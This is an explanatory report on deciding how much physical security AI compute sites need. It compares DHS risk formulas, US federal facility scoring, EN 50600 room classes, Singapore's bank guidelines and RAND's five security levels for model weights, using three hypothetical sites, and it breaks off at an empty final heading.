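# Deciding How Much Physical Security Each AI Data Centre Needs

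## What is protected, from whom, and who decides

A compute site is a data centre, or part of one, that trains or runs artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some are rural campuses that draw as much power as a city; others fill a floor or two of a rented building. They differ in what they hold, who might attack them and how fast help can arrive. Operators and governments therefore have to choose between protecting each site according to its own risk and holding every site to the same minimum. The choice covers fences, locks, sensors, guards and the layout of buildings. It also depends on which loss the defender wants to prevent, since a spy and a saboteur would often pick different sites.

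### Inside a compute site

The chips that do the calculating sit in servers mounted in racks, and most of the other equipment powers or cools them. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) describes how a typical site gets and uses its power. Electricity comes from the grid, through a dedicated substation at large sites. Batteries cover the first minutes of a power cut, and diesel generators take over if it lasts. The hardware in the racks uses 70 to 90 per cent of the electricity, and cooling takes 10 to 30 per cent. Fibre cables connect the building to the internet.

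This supporting plant costs little compared with the equipment that depends on it. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* quotes estimates from the broker Bernstein that put transformers at about 5 per cent of the cost of a large data centre and cooling at about 4 per cent. But a site that loses its transformers cannot run any of its chips once the generators run out of fuel.

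The amount at stake at a single site has grown quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *AI data centers* that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. When the group launched its public database of the largest sites, 13 American data centres held roughly 15 per cent of all the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

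Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, also need protection, because whoever copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), explains why they deserve separate treatment. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes of storage, so they are awkward to move unnoticed but still small enough to carry.

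Staff come and go, carrying know-how in their heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats that know-how as a separate asset from model weights. An operator can gather weights onto a few guarded servers, but techniques are spread across conversations, documents and people, so guarding a data centre does little to protect them.

### Three kinds of loss

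An attacker can copy the weights, carry off the hardware, or do damage that stops the work. These losses rank sites differently.

The consequences of weight theft extend furthest beyond the owner. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and redistribute it, and that a rival state could erase years of technological lead. The owner cannot make stolen weights secret again. There were no confirmed, publicly documented cases up to December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice. Leaks have happened. RAND counts at least one, arguably two, among the most capable models of their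 time, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

Stolen weights do the same harm whichever building they came from, so every site with a full copy ranks equally high on consequence. Sites differ in how easily someone could reach the copy. During training, the weights keep changing and stay within a few tightly managed clusters. Afterwards, developers place finished copies on many machines, often in other companies' buildings, and leave them there for long periods. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) draws this contrast and concludes that the inference stage, when a model serves its users, is more exposed than training. One response is to keep fewer copies. RAND recommends centralising them on a limited number of monitored systems, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further and proposes confining a model to the data centre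 that trained it and perhaps a few others. Both measures would reduce the number of sites that need heavy protection, but they would be difficult for a business that serves millions of users from many places.

Fences also have a limited part in stopping this kind of theft, since someone who copies weights over a network never meets one.

A planner concerned with hardware theft would rank sites by the value of the equipment a thief could take and sell. But the large thefts reported so far happened on the road, where stronger walls at the data centre would not have prevented them. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* cites an NBC investigation that put losses in transit at more than $100 million since June 2026. One trailer bound for Georgia held $13 million of server equipment, according to IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment*,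 which also cautions that nobody has publicly established where individual shipments went.

The harm from damaging a site depends on how hard the site is to replace. A training cluster is many chips linked to train one model, usually in one place, and a developer that loses it may have no other site large enough to resume the run. An inference site runs finished models for users. If it is destroyed, other sites with the same weights can serve its users, provided they have capacity to spare. An inference site may therefore be a much less valuable target for saboteurs than a training cluster, even if it is equally valuable to spies.

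### Three invented sites

Three hypothetical sites illustrate the differences. Site A is a 500-megawatt rural training campus with its own substation. One developer owns the land, the buildings and the chips, and the nearest police are 40 minutes away. Site B takes up two floors of a shared city building, where the same developer rents chips from a cloud company to serve its finished model. Four other sites serve the same model, and police can reach Site B in eight minutes. Site C is a small building on an industrial estate, empty at night, with police 20 minutes away. It runs openly published models for local firms. Its operator believes the site holds no secret weights, based on an inventory that no outsider has checked.

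| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret weights on site | Yes, in training and finished | Yes, finished | None, on the operator's belief |
| Loss if someone copies them | Very high | Very high | None, if the belief is right |
| Hardware to steal | Most | Moderate | Little |
| Loss if the work stops | High: no substitute | Moderate: four other sites | Low |
| Police arrival | 40 minutes | 8 minutes | 20 minutes |

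A published model doesn't need protection from copying, because anyone can already download it. Site C's low rank therefore depends entirely on the inventory being accurate. If an engineer has left a copy of the secret model on its servers, Site C should rank with A and B in the most important row.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security planners split risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and the usual definitions come from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The DHS *Risk Lexicon* (2010) expresses the threat from a deliberate attacker as the likelihood that someone attempts an attack, given both intent and capability. Vulnerability is the likelihood that an attempted attack succeeds. Consequence is the resulting loss, both direct (injuries, wrecked equipment, interrupted business) and indirect (whatever follows from those), and DHS notes that indirect losses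 may be larger and last longer. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted that treating risk as a function of these three quantities is a suitable framework.

In a hypothetical example from DHS, there is a 5 per cent chance that someone attempts an attack. Staff fail to stop an attack 10 per cent of the time, and when they fail, the security equipment fails 30 per cent of the time. The vulnerability is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 per cent, and the chance of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.03, or 0.15 per cent. Multiplying that chance by the consequence gives the expected loss.

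The 5 per cent is the least reliable figure. DHS accepts that catastrophic terrorist attacks are too rare for past frequencies to give a precise probability, so the number has to come from a threat assessment, which is a judgement of who might attack, by what means and how likely they are to do so. Possible attackers of a compute site include thieves, protesters, insiders with a valid badge, terrorists, foreign intelligence services and, since the drone strikes on data centres in 2026, armed forces. A defence that works against one of them may be useless against another.

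### Deter, detect, delay, respond

Physical protection should deter attackers from trying, detect those who try, delay them, and bring a response that stops them. *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010), a set of training slides from the American nuclear-weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, explains that after the first alarm, there must be enough time to assess it and get responders to the intruder before the intruder finishes.

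Barriers give police more time to respond only if the intruder meets them after being detected. Suppose an intruder at site B needs 12 minutes to get from the outer door to the servers and finish, and police arrive eight minutes after the alarm. If a sensor at the outer door raises the alarm, police arrive four minutes before the intruder finishes. If the first working sensor is on the server room and the intruder passes it with five minutes left, police arrive three minutes too late, even though the doors and locks are the same. At site A, where police are 40 minutes away, 12 minutes of barriers help only if the operator keeps its own guards there. The time available also depends on the kind of loss, because someone stealing racks still has to get them out of the gate, whereas a saboteur is done on reaching the transformers.

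Deterrence is harder to give credit for. The Sandia slides call it impossible to measure, and the speaker's notes compare the defender to a hunter facing a bear, who only has to do better than the next hunter. On response, the notes acknowledge that the private guards in question had never faced an attack, so nobody knew how they would perform under fire.

Espionage calls for different protection from forcible attack. Against forcible attack, such as theft or terrorism, Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) advises owners to use deterrence, detection and delay. Against espionage, NPSA's *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023) recommends placing barriers, access control and detection as close to the asset as possible, with more emphasis on detection than delay. This approach also helps against insiders, who already have access past the perimeter.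 A developer worried about both forcible attack and espionage at site A needs both approaches, and much of the money spent on one does little for the other.

### One minimum or several grades

Graded security, also called proportionate security, increases protection with a site's assessed risk, usually through tiers that each require a set of measures. A uniform baseline requires the same minimum measures at every site. The two can be combined by adding tiers above a baseline, so the practical dispute is over how high the baseline should be and how much to add for the highest-risk sites.

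The first argument for grading is that money is limited and consequences differ greatly between sites. As an illustration with invented dollar amounts, suppose that the DHS figures are yearly, that theft of the weights at site A or B would cost society $10 billion, and that the worst loss at site C is $20 million. The expected yearly loss is then $15 million at A or B and $30,000 at C. A package of measures that halves the vulnerability reduces that loss by $7.5 million a year at A or B and $15,000 at C. If the package costs $1 million a year, it is well worth buying for A and B but not for C.

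That sum treats the 5 per cent as fixed, but attackers can see which sites are protected and choose others, which is the first argument for a uniform baseline. Barriers around only one of several neighbouring government buildings may send the attacker to an unprotected one. This is displacement, which DHS calls threat shifting. DHS adds that shifting often delays attackers, requires extra resources, exposes them to more surveillance, or leaves them with a less valuable target. It can also leave the defender worse off, if the new target is easier or more damaging to hit.

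Which of these happens depends on what the sites have in common. A saboteur driven from A to C does far less harm, so grading has worked. But a thief seeking model weights who is driven from A to B gets the same model. Grading by size or cost would fail in this way, and so would grading based on an inventory that is wrong about C.

### Who decides, and who pays

According to NPSA, the operator of most data centres is responsible for the perimeter, the site and the building. A company that owns its facility sets the security level from its own risk assessment. Elsewhere the level should meet customers' expectations, and NPSA advises that customers receive the security details under a confidentiality agreement when they tender. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that about 60 per cent of data centres were owner-run and 40 per cent shared. Jain and colleagues point out that in rented space the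 model's developer keeps control of its software but gives up physical control of the machines. At site B the developer owns the weights, a cloud company owns the chips, and a landlord owns the building and hires the guards, so each risks a different loss.

Insurers influence security through the premiums they charge and the conditions they set. They care about the losses they cover, so an insurer covering buildings, equipment and lost income has good reason to worry about fire and theft but little reason to worry about copied model weights. Governments can write rules, set requirements as customers, or give advice, as NPSA does.

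The case for government involvement rests on a gap between private and public losses. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives two reasons why AI companies will spend too little on security, even though they have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. First, they bear only a fraction of the harm. If a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in wartime, for example, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. Second, a company that spends heavily on security loses ground to rivals that do not. In the example above, suppose that $1 billion of the $10 billion loss would fall on the developer. The same package would then save the developer $750,000 a year, less than its $1 million cost. The developer would sensibly decline it, even though it would save everyone else $6.75 million a year.

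The gap between security's value to the owner and its value to the public depends on the type of loss. Stolen chips and idle buildings hurt mainly owners and insurers, who need little prompting to protect against them, though users also suffer when a service stops. The gap is widest for stolen weights. Displacement can even lead an owner to spend more than society would want, since a fence that sends attackers to a neighbour benefits the owner but may prevent no harm overall.

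According to RAND, flexible frameworks let each organisation define its own needs, so organisations reach very different ideas of how much security is enough. RAND considers this reasonable where they are mainly responsible for their own economic well-being, but a problem where a breach would harm society at large. For that reason, its five Security Levels, each matched to a stronger class of attacker, lean towards prescription, though they cover only theft of model weights. Nevo, first author of the RAND work, also wants public funding, up to government-owned facilities costing tens of billions of dollars. He gives reasons to expect underspending but does not measure how large it is, which a government would need to know to decide how much to add at a given site.

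## How operators and building standards grade a site

Before deciding how much protection a site needs, an operator needs a site risk assessment, which records what is there, who might want it and how they could get at it. British guidance sets out the steps and leaves the grading to the owner. American federal agencies add up points to assign a site a level from I to V, while European and international building standards grade individual rooms. Singapore's financial regulator asks banks to assess each data centre and its surroundings but assigns no grade.

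### The assessment, step by step

NPSA's *Data Centre Security*, a summary for senior leaders, says that no single approach suits every data centre. NPSA asks owners to identify assets and threats, assess the risks, develop a strategy, put measures in place and review them periodically. Site B, the two rented floors from which a developer serves its finished model, is an example of how this process works.

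The list of assets starts with the model weights, the chips and the service to users. It should also include things the site cannot run without, even if nobody would steal them. NPSA highlights the building management system, which usually controls heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Disrupting it could cause an outage. The list should also include drawings of the site. NPSA advises owners to talk to planning officials early to keep sensitive details off public planning portals.

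The assessor then names the attackers and matches each to the asset they would want. At site B the saboteur can rank below the spy, because other sites could take over the service. NPSA also asks owners to think about how attackers prepare. Attackers who may get only one chance tend to study a site first, and staff who know what to look for may notice them.

Site B is close to police, but strangers share its lifts, its loading bay and perhaps a wall with the server room. Site A has space for a deep fence line but is far from help. An assessor also looks at flight paths, flood plains, roads that bring vehicles close to the building, and local crime. Under the American Interagency Security Committee's *The Risk Management Process* (2024), assessors should use crime figures for the past 12 months where they can get them, from a radius of up to a mile. In smaller cities they use figures for the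 whole city, and in rural areas they may need those for the postal district or county.

The longer British guidance for owners, also called *Data Centre Security*, lists seven areas of risk, starting with geography and ownership. DatacenterDynamics' *UK's NCSC and CPNI offer data center security guidance* explains that both can affect who has access to sensitive information.

Rating vulnerability means looking for ways in, and data centres have some unusual ones. NPSA recommends grilles on any vent, duct or wastewater pipe wide enough for a person to get through. Smaller ducts may need mesh, because an insider could use them to pass material out past security checks. Cable pit covers need locks and monitoring. The hardest case at site B is the meet-me room, where different companies' networks connect. NPSA counts it as part of the customer's boundary even though the customer doesn't control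 it. Surveys and interviews will find some of these gaps. The Interagency Security Committee also suggests tabletop exercises and "red team" tests, in which colleagues play the attacker.

Each measure then has to justify its cost. The committee distinguishes measures that are cost-prohibitive, because there isn't enough money for them, from those that are not cost-effective, because they would achieve too little. Stronger windows may not be cost-effective in a building whose lease ends next year, even if the budget would cover them. Someone then has to accept the remaining risk in writing. If the developer at site B wants a guard on the meet-me room and the landlord refuses, the developer can move out or accept the risk, and the assessment should record which it chose.

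DatacenterDynamics expected experienced operators to find the British guidance too general to be of much use. The criticism has some merit, because two competent assessors could follow every step at site B and reach different answers, and the steps include no common scale for comparing the results.

### Scoring buildings from I to V

The American federal scheme has such a scale. It dates from the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, when a truck bomb destroyed a federal building. The president created the Interagency Security Committee that October. Its standards cover buildings that federal employees occupy for non-military work, so they don't apply to a private compute site, even one that has duties under laws that designate data centres as critical. But the committee publishes its scoring rules, so anyone can try them on a compute site.

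An assessor gives the building one to four points on each of five factors, which all carry equal weight.

| Factor | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission criticality | Minimum | Low | Medium | High |
| Symbolism | Minimum | Low | Medium | High |
| People in the building | Under 100 | 101–250 | 251–750 | Over 750 |
| Floor area (square feet) | Up to 10,000 | 10,001–100,000 | 100,001–250,000 | Over 250,000 |
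| Threat to tenants | Minimum | Low | Medium | High |

A total of 5 to 7 points gives Facility Security Level I, 8 to 12 gives Level II, 13 to 17 gives Level III and 18 to 20 gives Level IV. The tenants can raise or lower the level by one for reasons the factors don't cover, but must record why. A short stay in the building might justify a lower level, and possible knock-on damage to other infrastructure might justify a higher one. A specific threat is not a valid reason to raise the level, because the committee leaves such threats to the risk assessment.

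Level V has no point range. Agencies assign it themselves, and the committee suggests considering it for a building that scores high on mission criticality or symbolism and is unique or nearly unique.

These rules are older than the current AI industry. The Department of Commerce's *ISC Facility Security Level Determination Matrix* (2008) had the same five factors and nearly the same bands.

The three invented sites can be scored as if their operators were federal agencies. Suppose that site A has 80 people at any one time in a million square feet of buildings, site B has 40 people in 40,000 square feet in a district with moderate crime, and site C has five people in 8,000 square feet in a low-crime area. Sites A and B get 4 points for mission criticality if the assessor accepts that stolen weights could cause significant loss of life, which is one of the committee's criteria for the top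 score. None of the sites has government signs or much contact with the public.

| Factor | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission criticality | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Symbolism | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| People | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Floor area | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Threat to tenants | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| Level on points | II | II | I |

Site A is Level II, a lower level than an ordinary regional headquarters would get. A headquarters with 800 staff, a large building, a sign outside and a moderately important mission might get 3 points for mission, 2 for symbolism, 4 for people, 4 for floor area and 2 for threat. Its total of 15 would put it at Level III.

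Mission criticality is the factor that should reflect what site A holds, but it does not affect the result. The other four factors add up to 7, so the total lies between 8 and 11 however important the assessor thinks the model weights are, and every total in that range gives Level II. A nursery would take site A to 14 points and Level III, because the committee gives any building with one the top score for population. A building with fewer than 100 people and no nursery cannot score more than 17, so it cannot reach Level IV on points, however valuable its contents.

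Counting people makes sense for offices because, as the committee points out, many terrorist groups aim for mass casualties, but it works badly for a building full of machines. None of the five factors includes the distance to the nearest police station. Site A's remoteness even lowers its score, because there is little crime nearby.

The committee foresaw a version of this problem. It describes a research laboratory with few staff, a small building and little symbolic value that may be the only one in the country doing vital work on disease. The importance of that mission should far outweigh the low scores, and the agency can raise the laboratory to Level V. A similar argument applies to site A, because its developer has no substitute for it. A more cautious agency could cite the cost of replacing the site, use the one-level adjustment and stop at Level III. Site A could therefore be graded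 II, III or V, depending on the agency's judgement.

The case for rating Site B at Level V is weaker, because four other sites serve the same model. The one-of-a-kind test therefore works for sabotage but not for weight theft, since every copy is worth the same to a thief.

The tenants who set the security level must also fund the measures it requires, so they have a financial interest in the outcome. If the landlord or the agency's security advisers disagree with them, one of the committee's regional advisers can mediate, and senior officials decide if mediation fails.

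### From a level to a set of measures

Each level corresponds to a baseline of protection, from minimum at Level I to very high at Level V. The security measures are in an appendix marked for official use only, according to CISA's *Interagency Security Committee Policies, Standards, Best Practices, Guidance Documents, and White Papers*, so outsiders can follow the scoring but can't check what a Level II building has to install.

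Planners use the baseline for a new building or lease only until security staff have assessed the actual site. The assessment must cover every event in another restricted appendix, the design-basis threat report, which describes the kinds of attacker that federal buildings face and their capabilities. The assessor rates the risk of each event separately and chooses measures to match. In the committee's examples, a medium baseline is too weak where the risk of theft is very high and wasteful where the risk of robbery is minimal.

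This second stage could make up for site A's low score. An assessor might rate sabotage of the substation very high and leave robbery at minimum, and the measures would follow those ratings. The level would still determine how often the site is reassessed, which is at least every five years at Levels I and II and every three years at Levels III to V. Five years is a long time when the industry's largest sites are growing so fast. The committee also asks for a review to be considered when tenants change, but a secret model could arrive at site C without any change of tenant.

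When an agency can't achieve the level of protection it needs, it works down one level at a time until it reaches one it can achieve. In the committee's example, a building has air intakes at ground level that ought to be on the roof. If the building's structure makes it impossible to move them, the agency considers cameras and guard patrols instead. The agency must record the gap as an accepted risk, and refusing to fund the protection also counts as accepting the risk. No building may fall below the Level I minimum, so the American scheme adds graded protection to a low uniform baseline.

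The committee's rule for shared buildings would matter at site B. A shared building takes the highest rating of any federal tenant for mission criticality and threat. A high-risk tenant in a low-risk building then has to accept too little security or ask its neighbours to share the cost and inconvenience of more. The committee prefers to group tenants with similar needs, and accepts that a high-risk tenant may need its own building, even at great cost. The equivalent for AI developers would be to move secret models out of shared city buildings, or at least to group them in the same few.

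### Grading rooms instead of buildings

The European data centre standard, EN 50600, grades each space in a building separately. This is useful for site B, where a single grade for the whole building would be a poor guide to the two floors that matter. According to TÜV NORD's *EN 50600 Data Center Standard* (2025), a white paper from a German certification company, each room or zone gets a protection class for each of five hazards: unauthorised access, intrusion, fire, environmental events inside the data centre (such as flooding or dust), and environmental events outside it. The last hazard has three classes and the others have four. A higher class usually brings more requirements.

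For unauthorised access, a data centre must use at least three of the four classes, so it cannot rely on a single locked door. The classes for intrusion follow EN 1627, a separate standard for how well parts of a building resist force. Electrical and mechanical rooms belong in class 3.

At site A, an operator might put the grounds in class 1, the offices in class 2, the electrical and cooling rooms in class 3 and the server halls in class 4. This would give strong protection to the power and cooling equipment, which is cheap but essential. Site C's electrical rooms would also need class 3 to conform to the standard, so a standard that grades rooms within a building also sets a partial baseline across buildings.

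The international standard ISO/IEC 22237 is based on EN 50600 and works much the same way. Its security part, *Information technology — Data centre facilities and infrastructures — Part 6* (2024), covers the same five hazards.

Protection classes make up only one of three classifications in EN 50600. Another consists of four availability classes, which describe how well the site keeps running:

- Class 1 has a single path for power, cooling and cabling.
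- Class 2 adds spare components to that path.
- Class 3 has several paths, so that staff can repair one while the site runs.
- Class 4 also tolerates faults, except during maintenance.

The American standard TIA-942, from the Telecommunications Industry Association, is closer to these availability classes than to the protection classes. It rates facilities from 1 to 4, and a site with the top rating keeps running after any single fault. Requirements for construction and access control also rise with the rating, but the standard's main purpose is uptime. Customers can therefore learn a good deal from a top rating about how a site handles power cuts, but much less about how well it resists spies. Duplicate power paths make sabotage harder if they don't run through the same room, but they don't prevent theft. The rating could even mislead customers about security needs, because a training campus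 that can resume from saved work after a power cut may need only a modest rating, although it holds its developer's most valuable weights.

Uptime also shapes the risk analysis that EN 50600 requires at the start. The operator places each possible event on a grid of probability and impact, each rated from 1 to 4. As TÜV NORD reproduces the scale, an impact of 1 means the loss of non-critical services, 2 means part of a critical system fails but its backup remains intact, 3 means the backup is gone but the service continues, and 4 means the loss of a critical service or of life. Copying the weights at site B would interrupt no service, so on a literal reading the theft would sit at the bottom of the scale or off it, even though it is the most expensive loss in the example. An operator can add its own scale for secrets, and a developer that uses EN 50600 for a compute site would need to.

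Certification doesn't establish how well an operator has done this. TÜV NORD points out that EN 50600 has no official evaluation scheme, so assessors interpret it differently and their certificates are hard to compare. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, because it certifies sites against its own catalogue of criteria. But the problem is real. Some requirements depend on the operator's own risk analysis, and the standard doesn't specify which measures address which risks, so two sites with the same certificate may have prepared for quite different attackers.

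### Singapore's rule for banks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Technology Risk Management Guidelines* (2021) ask financial institutions to carry out a threat and vulnerability risk assessment of their data centres. The assessment should identify weaknesses and the protection needed against physical and environmental threats, such as floods, electrical surges and terrorism. It should also consider the political and economic climate of the country where the data centre is located, so a bank might have to protect identical buildings in two countries differently.

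The guidelines have no points or levels. Under them, a bank should revisit its assessment after any significant change in the threat landscape or any material change around the data centre, whereas the American committee sets a fixed schedule for reviews. Drone strikes on data centres in a neighbouring country would be an obvious reason for a new review, even if the bank had just finished one.

Whatever the assessment finds, every data centre should have round-the-clock monitoring, escorts for visitors and restricted access to equipment racks. The backup site should be far enough from the main one that a local failure of power or telecommunications cannot affect both.

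WongPartnership's *MAS Releases Revised Technology Risk Management Guidelines* explains that the guidelines are not legally binding, but that the regulator considers how well a firm observes them when it assesses that firm's risk. Banks therefore have a reason to question the companies that house their servers, and those companies publish answers. Oracle (2023) issued an advisory that addresses the guidelines section by section for its cloud service, including the section on data centres. Singtel's *Assessing the threat and vulnerability risk for data centres* says that assessments vary with how critical the site is, where it is, and whether it has several tenants and of what type. It adds that some sites may fall short because of limitations that are hard to fix. Singtel is a telecommunications company that sells data centre space, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the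 point is sound. A bad neighbour is harder to fix than a lack of locks once a site is built, so assessing the location is most useful before construction starts.

### Faults in scores and grids

These schemes record expert judgement about which features of a site matter and which measures suit them, but they do not show that the measures work. The Interagency Security Committee warns that no amount of analysis or protection can guarantee safety, and it requires agencies to test their measures as the last step of its process. Audits of federal buildings provide a different kind of evidence, because auditors can compare the paperwork with security in practice.

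The arithmetic also has faults. The DHS example multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, so a loss that nobody is likely to cause counts for little. The American building score adds its factors, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. A very large warehouse of office furniture gets 4 points for floor area, the same number that site A gets for holding weights whose theft could lead to deaths.

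Grids combine wide categories, so very different events can get the same rating. An hour without a critical service and a fire that kills ten people both rate 4 on the EN 50600 impact scale. Wide categories can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose an operator defines low probability as 1 to 10 per cent a year and medium as 10 to 50 per cent, and puts all losses between $10 million and $100 million in one impact band. A 9 per cent chance of losing $90 million is an expected loss of $8.1 million a year, while an 11 per cent chance of losing $11 million is an expected loss of $1.2 million. The grid ranks the second risk higher, although the first has nearly seven times the expected loss.

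Small changes near the edge of a band can matter more than they should. Site A is a counterexample to the committee's argument that using several factors almost eliminates this problem. The committee allows an extra point for symbolism where a large area of land makes a site a more attractive target. That point would bring site A to 12, and growing from 99 people to 101 would then raise it to 13 and Level III.

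Visible security can raise the score used to decide how much security a site needs, because a building that people perceive as well protected gets 3 points for symbolism. If site A put up an imposing fence and posted visible guards but changed nothing inside, its symbolism score could rise from 1 to 3 and its total from 11 to 13, which is also Level III.

An operator can avoid some of these faults by rating theft of weights, theft of hardware and sabotage separately, and by recording a range of probabilities and losses wherever it has grounds for one. Sites A and B, which both score 11 points, would then no longer look identical.

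## Security levels written for AI systems

The American building score puts site A at Level II no matter how valuable its model weights are. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* instead bases security on the weights, with five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, that each have a list of measures. A developer finds the level for a model by deciding which attackers it has to keep out. Other groups have since begun turning the top level into rules for buildings. The American standards agency has also started work on AI data centres, though its first draft does not cover the building itself.

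### Five attackers, five levels

RAND ranks attackers by the resources behind an operation: money, expertise, staff, equipment and any access they already have to the target. It combines these on one scale, so each class can do everything the class below it can. Each security level likewise includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Physical measures added at the data centre |
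|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random | Whatever a cloud provider's data centre already has |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guards, entry for authorised people only, a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, insiders, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies | Guards or locks at all times, frequent sweeps for intruders, routine sweeps for hidden devices |
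| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | More guards and electronic monitoring, a detailed log of all access, no outside devices near the weights |
| SL5 | The few operations that the strongest states care about most | Many more guards, supervision of everyone inside, rigorous device inspections, most communications disabled in hardware |

At the top of the scale, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public. They spend years on it, with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

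RAND's top two classes of operations differ mostly in priority. The fourth class covers operations that the leading nations can carry out more than 100 times a year, and the fifth covers the few they want most. If a foreign agency treats the model at site A as one of a hundred targets, SL4 might be enough. If the agency's government then makes the model a national priority, the operation moves up to the fifth class and site A needs SL5, even though nothing at the site has changed.

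Unlike the restricted design-basis threat report for federal buildings, RAND's description of the attackers is public, so anyone can dispute it.

Most of the measures at each level concern software, passwords and staff, and only a few are physical. But RAND warns that extra effort in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, so a site with excellent software security and a badly guarded door has not reached SL3.

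RAND also asks for independent layers of security, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the others. SL3 requires two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. The number rises because a state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found, and may be able to use several at once.

Even so, RAND claims less for its highest security level, SL5, than for its lowest, SL1. It says a system at SL1 can "likely" thwart its attackers, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers.

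### How RAND set the levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies. It identified 38 ways to gain access to model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and with the experts' help scored how feasible each was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It then assigned measures against each method to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. If an armed break-in scored 1 for the two weakest classes of attacker and 2 for the next, for example, measures against it would start at SL3.

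The scores are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts mostly agreed about hacking, but their answers about physical intrusion varied widely. They also agreed more about weak attackers than strong ones. The physical measures at SL4 and SL5 therefore rest on the least reliable judgements in the scheme.

The experts disagreed more deeply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest one. If the first group is right, site A can save the whole cost of going beyond SL3. If the second is right, going beyond SL3 may help against ordinary state operations but won't stop a top-priority one. RAND looked for reasonable compromises and set its levels between these views, which is a sensible way to write guidance but doesn't show which view is right.

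Another difficulty with putting every attacker on one scale is that the third class combines terrorists, disgruntled employees and industrial spies, although the measures against them only partly overlap. RAND acknowledges this but groups them because defending against each costs about the same. SL3 includes the measures for all of them, so a developer worried only about insiders would also pay for protection against terrorists.

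### What the levels leave out

The scheme covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, not keeping a model running. RAND's list of methods includes armed break-ins and military takeover, but only as ways of reaching the weights.

A site could therefore reach SL5 and still lose power if someone wrecks its substation. Meeting SL5 might even slow the recovery, because RAND puts security well ahead of availability at that level. Engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault in a model that customers depend on.

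An SL number does not measure how well a building would withstand a saboteur, so a developer choosing between sites needs a second assessment of Site A to judge that.

### A draft standard for the top level

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that brings together security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data centre companies. Version 0.1 came out in March 2026. The draft is broader than RAND's scheme because it aims to keep models and research secret, unaltered and available.

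Much of the draft's material on physical security comes from Intelligence Community Directive 705, which sets American rules for rooms where staff handle classified intelligence. The draft divides a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. Any system with network access to protected information must be in a Red Zone. A Black Zone has no network path to that information, though it can be in the same building. The rule also covers offices, so a researcher in San Francisco who works on the protected network needs a Red Zone there.

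A Red Zone is enclosed by walls, a floor and a ceiling with no gaps. It has no windows unless a safety code requires them, and those must not open. Pipes and air ducts must not create a way through. Shielding keeps in the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a well-equipped spy can pick up. Power conditioning stops anyone from learning about the work inside by measuring the electricity supply. Wireless devices are banned.

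The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing commercial standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on those signals outside classified settings. This supports the Task Force's decision to borrow from the intelligence agencies.

People enter through a small vestibule with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Staff with the operator's highest clearance may enter unescorted. Everyone else, including suppliers' repair staff, needs a constant escort who holds that clearance. Two authorised people must be present at all times. This two-person rule makes it harder for a corrupt or blackmailed employee to do damage alone, but it doesn't help if the two collude.

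The draft also adopts the intelligence rules on alarms. Responders must arrive within 5 minutes if protected material is left in the open, and within 15 minutes if staff lock it in approved containers when they leave. Site B's police are 8 minutes away, so they would meet only the 15-minute limit. A running server can't be locked in a safe overnight, so a server hall looks more like open storage, and site B would probably need its own guards. Site A would need them under either limit, because its police are 40 minutes away. Whether 5 minutes is fast enough depends on how long the barriers delay an intruder.

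The adapted rules are weaker than the originals in one way, because they let the operator's own chief security officer or site security manager decide whether a room passes. The company would be approving rooms that it also has to pay for, so it would have the same incentive to accept less security that tenants of federal buildings have.

The Task Force also doubts that private companies can vet staff well enough, because they lack a government's powers to investigate applicants. The draft leaves open whether the state has to be involved. Physical security depends on this vetting because guards, escorts and two-person entry all rely on the people who hold clearances.

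### Theft alone, or sabotage too

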